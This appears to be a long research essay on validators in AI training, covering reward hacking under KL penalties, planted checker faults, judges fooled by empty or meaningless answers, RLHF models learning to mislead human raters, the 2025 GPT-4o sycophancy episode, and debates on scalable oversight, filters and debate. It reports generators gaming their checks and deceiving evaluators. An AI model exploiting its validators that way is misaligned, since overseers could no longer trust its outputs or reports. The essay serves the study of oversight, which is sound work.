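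With *light-tailed* errors, such as those of a normal distribution, p(t) shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2). A generator with a KL budget of k can then produce errors of size t in a fraction ε = 2k/t² of its outputs, which raises the average score by 2k/t. This gain shrinks as t grows, so seeking more extreme errors doesn't help. With *heavy-tailed* errors, p(t) might shrink only like 1/t². The fraction is then ε = k/(2 log t), and the score rises by kt/(2 log t), which grows without limit as t increases. With a KL budget of 0.1, errors of size 1,000 add about 7 points to the average score, and errors of size a million add about 3,600. In both cases the generator behaves normally more than 99% of the time and has not improved.

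Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are heavy-tailed, some generators reach an arbitrarily high reward with no more real value than the starting generator, even under a KL penalty. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty lets the real value grow without limit. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, which is reassuring but does not explain the decline in the 2022 curves. A likely reason for the decline is that errors depend on quality. In the best-of-n example, no score exceeded 10, but selection still went wrong because the most overrated outputs were also the worst.

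### Errors within the generator's reach

Random errors are fairly harmless in training, and a short calculation shows why. Write r* for the reward an output deserves, 0 or 1. If the validator's errors depend on nothing else, the reward it gives is on average

ρ⁺ + J × r*, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

and ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant ρ⁺. As long as J is above zero, correct outputs still get more reward than wrong ones on average, and the generator learns in the right direction, only with a weaker signal. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. The model still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. There are limits to this tolerance, since a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

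In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that a generator can learn to trigger. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact checker, and added one kind of error at a time to that checker. Both models started with about 20% of answers right.

| Error planted in the checker | Right after training, Qwen3-1.7B | Right after training, OLMo3-7B |
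|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing keyword A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing keyword B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

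The false rejections mostly slowed the generator down, because it could learn to avoid the rejected format. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to write answers whose language the identification program got wrong. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

With near misses and keyword A, training stalled because almost every output soon passed, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every output passes. Keyword B did more damage because outputs containing it tended to present an invented number as though the model had computed it. Rewarding the keyword therefore also rewarded inventing numbers. Outputs containing keyword A mostly still worked through the sum correctly.

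Egashira and colleagues express this difference as a *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs with a given feature would get from an exact checker. It is positive if those outputs are right more often than the others in their group. They then repeated the experiment with many short phrases, one training run for each. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Share of outputs with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Share right at the end |
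|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrases in the top two rows were associated with wrong answers almost equally strongly. The model began to use the more common phrase habitually, which destroyed its ability to answer correctly. The rarer phrase disappeared because correct answers also earned reward and seldom contained it. Phrases associated with right answers became more frequent as those answers did, and training stalled once the checker accepted nearly everything.

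A developer could not have predicted these results from the validator's initial error rate. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer lets through fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, yet it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards guessing consistently too high or too low. The starting model also mattered, since a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never produced keyword B and so learned as if the validator had no fault. When keyword B earned a pass only half the time, the models did not exploit it.

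Planted errors in simple sums differ greatly from the mixture of faults in a real judge, though a model with 32 billion parameters showed the same three outcomes of delay, stalling and collapse. The experiment is strong evidence about the mechanism, but it provides little evidence of how often real validators contain errors like keyword B.

### Better in tests, worse in training

Huang and colleagues studied ordinary validators of mathematical answers, with no planted faults. All of them compare an answer with a known correct answer, so any failure of the learned validators comes from using a trained network as the checker.

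The test set had 8,000 responses to problems from four collections, labelled by GPT-4o. On 1,000 examples from a wider set, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two people. On the responses of one strong model, when any of three widely used rule-based checkers accepted an answer, it was correct at least 99% of the time. But the weakest checker rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. The checkers rejected correct answers more often on harder problems and with stronger generators. On general science questions, they rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

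A *hybrid* checker recovers some correct answers that the rules reject. It applies the rules first, then uses a small language model to check only the rejected answers. Training with a hybrid that used an off-the-shelf language model raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by about a quarter.

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts. On the test, its recall among answers that the rules had rejected rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Training the generator against this judge looked normal for roughly 450 rounds. Then the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The generator had learned to produce nearly empty answers and long stretches of meaningless text, which the judge accepted.

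| Validator used in training | Mathematics, first training set | Mathematics, second training set | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then the judge fine-tuned by Huang and colleagues | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules, then general-verifier, another fine-tuned judge | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The mathematics scores are the best each run reached, so they don't show how far the third run's score fell afterwards. The last row shows that fine-tuning doesn't always lead to bad results. General-verifier also learned from labelled verdicts and writes out its reasoning before it decides, yet it gave better results than rules on all three training sets.

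A *discriminative* judge, which returns a verdict without written reasoning, also remained reliable. During training with one called xVerify, the reward never differed from GPT-4o's assessment by more than 0.004. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives a response more opportunity to influence the verdict. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on a few training runs, and the judges also differed in size and training data.

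They also attacked the judges directly, with 13 kinds of meaningless or misleading answer. In the categories in their main results, the judge they had fine-tuned accepted between 11% and 35% of these answers, and the larger xVerify model accepted at most 1.1%. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. One general-purpose judge with 72 billion parameters accepted at most 1.3%, while a mathematics-specialised judge of the same size accepted up to 38%.

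The off-the-shelf judge from the successful hybrid did badly in this test, accepting up to 26%, although no generator had exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues think their generator was too weak to find the judge's faults. A training run without exploitation is therefore evidence about that generator and validator together, and a stronger generator might exploit the same judge.

Chance also affects whether a generator exploits its judge. Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues trained a generator ten times against the same judge, changing only the random seed, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In work by Wang and colleagues, generators found six of eight biases planted in judges, after 68 to 478 training steps.

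### Judges of free text

The Gaia2 benchmark (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) shows how a learned component can weaken an otherwise strict validator. In it, AI agents use simulated phones to send messages, book rides and manage calendars. The validator compares every action that changes something with a list of actions a human annotator expected. A program checks the order and timing of actions, and the details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. A language model judges only free text, such as the wording of a message.

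On 450 human-labelled runs, the combined validator had a precision of 0.99. A language model judging the whole run by itself had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the runs it passed were failures.

When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version of the combined validator, the agent still learned to exploit it on search tasks. The only action to check in these tasks is a final message with the answer, so the exact checks could verify little. The agent filled these messages with increasingly complicated code until the judge accepted wrong answers. The team then added a message-style check to every task, and the exploit stopped in later experiments.

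Rubrics for open-ended work leave more to the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a weak judge scored medical answers against written criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, other judges that did not see the rubric preferred the original, untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria accurately, but the generator could satisfy them with answers that were worse in ways the criteria didn't mention. A more accurate judge of the same rubric cannot close this specification gap.

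### Accuracy that falls as generators improve

Developers usually measure a validator's error rates once, on a fixed set of outputs. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how those rates depend on which model produced the outputs. Fifteen language models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed this pattern, which also held for questions of knowledge and reasoning.

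Weak generators often contradict themselves or make visible errors. A strong generator may miss one case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the validator detects no problem.

Filtering with this judge therefore helps the weak generator more than the strong one. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions from both generators. If the weak one is right half the time, filtering raises its share of correct solutions from 50% to 74%. If the strong one is right 80% of the time, filtering raises its share only from 80% to 81%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. On moderately easy problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut a 27-billion-parameter model's lead over a 9-billion-parameter model from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, because it removed more of the weaker model's mistakes.

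Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers also get worse as generators improve, but by rejecting more correct answers. Those rejections mostly slow learning. A judge that accepts more wrong answers is more dangerous, at least when the wrong answers have something in common that a generator can learn.

Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, none of which had trained against the judge. A generator that trains against a judge adapts to that judge's particular errors, so the judge's accuracy could fall faster than you would predict from their figures. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet measured this directly during training.

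### Panels of judges

Taking the majority verdict of several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, and language models tend to do so because they learn from similar text. If nine judges were each wrong on 20% of outputs, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only about 2%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which the verdicts of nine leading judges were about as informative as two independent votes.

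The usual formula for the effective number of votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)c), where n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. If nine judges count as two, c is about 0.44. Adding more judges then helps little, because the effective number of votes can't exceed 1/c, or about 2.3.

Training makes shared errors even more important. A majority vote blocks many exploits, because a generator gains nothing from an output that fools only one of nine judges, but the generator still gains from an output that fools most of them. Cleverer ways of combining the votes have had mixed results. One method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in Kohli's study such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either in reinforcement learning.

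### People as validators

A generator can also learn to exploit the people who judge it. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. The trained models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted incorrect outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs.

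The judges were short of time, and all the results come from one training pipeline, so other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before treating those increases as typical. The direction of the effect fits Lang and colleagues' argument that training on approval rewards making a good impression. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' findings on language models as judges, since hurried people, like those models, have trouble spotting coherent mistakes.

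A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Part of the training reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and encouraged doubtful plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the added signals had weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Small user trials had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. People can sincerely enjoy an answer that serves them badly, so the users who gave a thumbs-up may not have been mistaken, and more reading time would not have changed their ratings.

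## Whether a weaker validator can judge a stronger generator

Judges tend to miss more errors as generators improve, and more time may not be enough when the generator understands the subject much better than the judge does. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Most hopes of solving it assume that checking work is easier than producing it, but the Qwen Team now argues that verification has become the harder task.

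### When checking is easier

A weaker validator can clearly judge a stronger generator on some problems. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), Cook imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone who has them can confirm the answer in a split second by multiplying. Similarly, a proof assistant's kernel may need only minutes to check a formal proof that took years to find.

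NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, and people often take this as evidence that checking is easier than solving in general. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

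His counterexample is a request for a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. A commenter on his post gives an example that reverses Cook's. It is easy to multiply two primes, but very hard to confirm, given only the product, that it has exactly two prime factors.

In both counterexamples, the generator has information that it does not give the validator. It could supply the primes it multiplied, and it could choose a program that obviously stops or include a proof. Several commenters therefore reply that a validator can reject anything it cannot check. This rejects some good outputs, which does little harm if the generator can produce another good one with better evidence.

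The reply works less well for a large codebase. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while anyone can quickly check whether it works properly. That is true of uploading a photo, but to check that the site never shows a private photo to a stranger, a validator has to establish that no request a stranger could send would reveal one. Testing can find a request that does, but even a thousand harmless requests don't prove that the code is secure. A formal proof could, but only after somebody had defined a leak and described the whole system in logic.

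Designs and research plans have the same asymmetry. An engineer can show that a bridge design is bad by naming one load that would break it, but to approve the design she has to consider every load it may have to bear. A critic can therefore often prove that a flaw exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the design is sound. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post thinks this asymmetry is enough for useful oversight, because AI systems can search for flaws and people can check the ones they report. Another asks when the process would end, since fixing every reported flaw doesn't show that none remain.

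### The dispute over alignment research

This disagreement matters most for *alignment research*, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, wants AI systems to do much of this research while people evaluate the results. He defended the plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which he wrote while working at OpenAI.

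Some of his evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, and reviewing one takes about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for the highest-rated papers.

Chance alone would produce much of the 77% agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that a paper accepted by one committee has about a 54% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 25% if they chose at random. Twelve hours of reading clearly gives reviewers some information, but one committee's verdict is still unreliable. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee is right, because both can miss the same flaw.

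Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to check what they contain, and the market is full of poor products. He also warns that an output designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. If a reviewer is afraid to run code because it may be malicious, rewriting it could be quicker than finding what is hidden in it.

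Wentworth and Paul Christiano, another co-author of the 2017 paper, had debated misleading outputs in the comments on an earlier post by Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth objects that rewarding proposals for looking good to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. He asks readers to imagine all the ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals. He expects only an exponentially small share of them to be good, because being good is a further, complicated requirement.

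Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ possible documents contain a correct solution. Perhaps 2³⁰⁰ would pass a quick evaluation during training, 2²⁵⁰ would still look right to an expert after a day, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. Even after five years, a document picked at random from those that looked right would have only about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being correct.

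Christiano thinks that counting documents misses what matters, which is whether an author would find it easier to fool the evaluators or to do the work. Applied to human authors, the same count would imply that almost all persuasive human research is wrong. He wrote that fooling the evaluators is obviously easier in short evaluations. In long evaluations, with similarly informed critics pointing out holes, he expects that it "rapidly becomes easier to just do good work", depending on the kind of work.

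He offered this as a judgement, without data. The experiment in which people had three to ten minutes fits what he said about short evaluations, but it doesn't show what happens when expert critics have weeks. In the planted-error experiments by Egashira and colleagues, what the generator already tended to produce could matter more than how many bad outputs would pass, which supports his point about counting.

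Wentworth replied that human authors can observe their own reasoning, so they can trust the process as well as the finished document. Reviewers can't observe an AI system's reasoning in this way, and it may be very different from an explanation people can follow. He and Christiano eventually agreed on the crux of their dispute. Christiano thinks people can delegate more safely as they get better at evaluating research, while Wentworth thinks improvement makes little difference until evaluation is almost perfect.

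In the same discussion, Leike takes a position between theirs. He doubts that unaided people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, but he is more hopeful about people who have AI systems to help them find flaws.

Wentworth gives an example in the comments on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). His uncle, who works in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple app to track customers, and the result was a mess. A commenter pointed out that you don't need to be a programmer to notice that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle had limited resources and couldn't tell which developers were competent. Being able to reject bad work only helps if good work is likely to turn up before the resources run out.

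People can also get better at judging, and Wentworth recommends that they study alignment themselves so that they can check more of what an AI system produces. But learning to judge may take most of the effort. A participant in the earlier discussion guessed that designing the encryption standard AES took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher. Joe Carlsmith, in *can we safely automate alignment research*, separates research that experiments or formal methods can check from "conceptual" research that they can't. He hopes that AI systems can do much of the checkable research, and that the results will help people automate the rest safely.

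### A limit on filters outside the model

A weaker validator may also lack the computing power to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this can happen with *filters*, programs outside a language model that block harmful requests before the model reads them or harmful outputs after the model produces them.

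Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests, there is a language model and a source of harmful requests to it that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but can't be solved without a set amount of computing time. Other versions rely on weaker assumptions and also apply to slower filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

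The theorem about outputs applies even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. For every language model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful under some definition of harm, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. The filter has no direct access to the definition of harm, just as a validator has no direct access to the intent.

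These are worst-case results. The proofs construct models that defeat filters, and the theorem about outputs also constructs the definition of harm. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models may behave in contrived ways. The theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but they don't show how often filters fail on the models that companies train, so a company's filter may still catch nearly every harmful request to its own model.

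Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, someone stole more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed theoretical. This example is a good reason to look for such weaknesses in real models, but it doesn't show how common they are.

The results also don't cover a validator that can inspect the model's internal workings, and the theorem about requests doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would keep using an untrusted model if they had an equally capable trusted filter. One answer is that the filter might recognise a good output that it couldn't have produced, which brings back the original dispute.

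### Questioning the generator

A validator can make up for some of its weakness by asking the generator questions. Suppose a person who cannot distinguish red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims they are different colours. The person puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the friend is telling the truth, they can always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

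In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful *prover* that it does not trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a very small probability. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

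The guarantee is stronger than any an LLM judge can give, but the prover and verifier need an exact claim. For the sorting program, the claim might be that every output satisfies Q₁ and Q₂, which require the right order and the same records as the input. A prover could convince the verifier of this, and the proof still wouldn't show that the user in Stockholm expects Öberg after Zimmer. As with an ordinary formal proof, the user's intent affects the check only if someone writes it into the claim.

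### One round of debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. The method does not require a formal claim.

Suppose an AI system has written 10,000 lines of code to manage an office's customer records, and the office manager asks whether the program can ever lose a customer. Debater A says no and debater B says yes. B claims that the step for merging duplicate records can merge the records of two different people. A replies that line 212 prevents this by comparing their customer numbers. B answers that line 212 compares only the first six digits, so it would treat customers 1048571 and 1048573 as the same person. The judge reads line 212, sees that B is right and rules for B.

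The judge has read only one line of the program. If line 212 had compared the full numbers, debater A could have quoted it and won. Each debater has a reason to find the other's mistakes, and each answer narrows the disagreement until the judge can settle it.

In the mathematical version, J is the judge's verdict on the finished debate, with 1 for a win by A. A has a winning strategy if

∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … J(a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …) = 1

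where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In words, A can make an opening statement such that, whatever B replies, A has an answer, and so on until the judge rules for A. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there are a million possible debates, but the judge has to read only one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theorem that Irving and colleagues proved. With optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE even though the judge has time only for quick checks. A judge who reads a single argument with no opponent can handle only NP.

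The theorem assumes that both debaters find the best possible statements and that the judge makes the final check correctly. Real debaters may fail to find the flaw in a false argument, especially if the other side has made the argument long and complicated. Later work, including a 2024 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, proves guarantees against dishonest AI systems. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the person's role in these analyses differs from that of a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

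The judge in the example needed to know what line 212 does and could find out by reading it. Suppose instead that B objects because the program merges a single customer's two records, one with a home address and one with a work address, and A agrees that it does. The judge then has to decide whether the office would count this as losing a customer. A manager can answer from her own intent. If the judge is a language model, it has to estimate that intent, so the debate ends in a model-based check. The debaters can then learn to exploit the judge's errors, just as any generator trained against a learned validator can.

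### What the experiments found

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that nobody really knew how well ideas like debate would work, and that he wanted to build prototypes to find out. Many of the experiments since 2023 compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises three such studies, whose judges included both people and language models. Judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

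That comparison might favour debate more than ordinary use would. A judge who always believes such a consultant will be right 50% of the time, but one who always believes a generator with 90% accuracy will be right 90% of the time. To improve on that, debate would have to expose some of the remaining errors without leading the judge to reject too many correct answers.

The largest recent test that examines human and AI judges separately is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). It used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. In five experiments with 507 people, debate helped the human judges correct their judgements. In more than 40 experiments with language-model judges, most settings showed no comparable gain, and the effects ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy. The study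 also tested groups of judges, because earlier research had found that combining people's judgements can improve accuracy.

This difference is a serious problem for using debate in training, where a generator may produce far more outputs than people could judge. The result for people is encouraging when they make important decisions themselves, but ten discoveries are a narrow basis for conclusions about software or research plans.

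*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a source of training rewards and reaches a more favourable conclusion. A weaker judge sees a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, and in debate it also sees a critic's position or argument. The study compares the resulting rewards with those from consultancy and from judging the answer alone. The favourable result is compatible with the mixed findings for AI judges, some of which also showed significant improvements. Developers would still have to test debate with their intended judge and task.

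Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. The same paper describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a wargame. They gave Elo ratings to the overseer and the system it oversaw. At the same Elo gap, debate had the highest success rate, but the rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger. *The Oversight Game* reports a similar finding from 2024 that weak language models could judge strong ones in some settings but failed when the gap became too large.

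### Training a generator to be easier to check

*Prover-verifier games* change the generator so that a weaker validator can follow its work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups them with debate because both use competition to bring out information that a weak judge might miss. In Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 version, a small verifier learns to predict whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it rates highly. The verifier then trains on solutions from both, and the process repeats.

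The sneaky prover finds the verifier's weaknesses while the developer can still correct them. The helpful prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can recognise as correct, and Kirchner and colleagues found that people with limited time also got better at checking its solutions. But the game requires knowing which solutions are correct. In mathematics, that usually means having an answer key. Without one, somebody has to label good and bad outputs, and both networks will learn from any errors in the labels.

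The lack of reliable labels is still a serious obstacle. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that his team had made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criterion of success, even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks his team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason don't improve the results. He remains optimistic because people can still read and understand what current models produce, and he expects this to hold for an AI system that does alignment research at a human level.

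## The dispute over whether a model of intent is needed

When a task has no clear criterion of success, a validator apparently must estimate what people wanted. Some researchers argue that this applies to nearly every task once the generator is powerful enough. Others think specifications could rule out the worst outcomes without describing anyone's wishes, and one of them hopes to specify alignment as a whole without mentioning people.

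### The outcome pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the best-known argument that short specifications fail, using a story. Someone in a wheelchair is outside a burning building with their elderly mother trapped inside, and they own an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The pump doesn't understand English, so they show it a photograph of their mother and set it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air and away from the centre.

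The pump only changes the odds of things that could have happened anyway. If an outcome has probability P without the pump, and the pump resets it with probability r, its new probability is proportional to

P × (1 − r)

Suppose, for example, that a weak pump keeps 10% of the futures in which the mother stays inside, 50% of those in which someone carries her to the street, and 90% of those in which an explosion throws her further. Suppose a strong pump keeps one in a billion, one in a million and one in a hundred, respectively.

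| Outcome | Chance without a pump | Chance with the weak pump | Chance with the strong pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 99% | 95% | 1% |
| Someone carries her to the street | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| An explosion throws her further | 0.001% | 0.009% | 90% |

Both pumps are set to the same goal and rank the outcomes in the same order. The weak pump makes a rescue about five times as likely and leaves an explosion very unlikely. With the strong pump, an explosion usually happens.

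Forbidding explosions doesn't solve the problem. In the story, the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user also cares about burns, the mother's state of mind and the family dog, which the goal doesn't mention. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button and strongly avoids futures in which the user presses it, but a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it. Any validator that relies on people's complaints has the same weakness, because it records nothing when people can't complain.

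The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A powerful optimiser can reach a stated goal by many routes, including some that nobody has thought of.
2. Almost anything people value could be what makes a route unacceptable, and nobody can tell in advance which values will matter.
3. A specification that leaves out some of those values therefore permits some terrible routes.
4. So the optimiser is safe only if its criterion includes all of them.

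Yudkowsky puts the conclusion this way: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

Narrow tasks avoid the problem at step 1. The sorting specification doesn't forbid emailing the customer file to a competitor, and it doesn't need to if the program runs on a machine with no network connection. Limiting what an output can do replaces many clauses in the specification. An AI agent asked to run the whole office can't be limited this way, because it needs email and a budget to do the job. The table also shows a gap between steps 3 and 4, since a specification may permit a terrible route that a weak optimiser would rarely take.

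In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people had read it as claiming that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand human values, which he says would obviously be false. The essay is about the *algorithmic complexity* of values, meaning the length of their shortest full description. All that detail has to get into whatever an AI system pursues, even if the system can already predict human values perfectly well. The same distinction applies to validators. A network may contain an excellent account of what people want, but that account doesn't improve a check that never uses it.

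### Values about things nobody observes

John Wentworth's *pointers problem* (2020) gives another reason to think that a validator needs a model of the person. People value things in their own picture of the world, and those things may never show up in anything they observe. For example, a parent whose child lives abroad wants the child to be safe, not just to receive reassuring messages.

The question of whether a model of intent is needed also comes up in ordinary office work. Two customer records with the same name and address may be duplicates, or they may belong to a father and son. The office manager thinks of a customer as a person, but the file contains only rows of text. If a program merges the father's record with the son's, she hasn't got what she wanted, even if nobody ever notices.

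Write z for the facts in her picture of the world, such as who the customers are, and o for what the validator can observe. Her values are a function u(z), so the best a validator can do is to average over the possibilities:

E[u(z) | o] = Σ u(z) × P(z | o)

If the records have a 10% chance of belonging to two people, and a wrong merge does twenty times as much harm as a leftover duplicate, the expected harm is 2 from merging and 0.9 from leaving them alone. The validator should reject the merge, even though the records are probably duplicates. It can't make this calculation without some representation of customers as people. If its model of the world uses different categories, it may have no variable that matches what she means by "customer".

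One reply is that people can often tie the concept beforehand to something checkable. The office could give each person a number, and "same customer" would mean "same number". *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* proposes doing this on a far larger scale, with specifications in a high-level language that has an explainable grounding in physical phenomena. The hope is that physical phenomena will remain a reliable basis even if AI changes the world dramatically. That's plausible for "this person is alive", but much less so for "this person was treated fairly".

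A customer number is still a stand-in for what the manager cares about, since a clerk may give one person two numbers. The Qwen Team generalised this point in 2026, arguing that every verifier is a proxy for intent. A verifier has to work from something outside the person's head, which can differ from what the person meant, and a generator optimised hard enough will find the difference. The claim is fair, but it doesn't favour a model of intent, because a reward model is also a proxy, like a test suite. It does imply that developers will have to keep repairing whichever verifier they use. The proxy can also be very close to the intent. When a mathematician asks for a proof of a formal statement that she wrote herself, the specification and the request are almost the same.

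### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a group of researchers including David Dalrymple introduced *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches that aim to prove quantitatively that an AI system's effects on the world will be acceptable. Each approach has three components. A hypothetical use would be checking an AI system that schedules weekly oxygen deliveries to a hospital.

The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. Here it could require that the hospital's tank never runs dry. It contains no estimate of what patients want, although whoever wrote it must have known that patients want to breathe.

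The *world model* describes how the system's actions affect the world outside it. It must cover both risks with known probabilities and *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody can justify a particular probability. For example, each delivery might fail with a probability somewhere between 1% and 3%, with no basis for a narrower estimate, and the tank might run dry only after three failures in a row.

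The *verifier* produces a proof, which other people can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. One way to write such a guarantee is

for every model m in M, P_m(the specification holds) ≥ 1 − ε

where M contains all the models that the evidence leaves open. The worst of them has a failure rate of 3%, so three particular deliveries all fail with probability 0.03³, or 0.0027%. A year of weekly deliveries contains 50 runs of three, so the chance that the tank runs dry during the year is at most 50 × 0.0027%, or about 0.14%.

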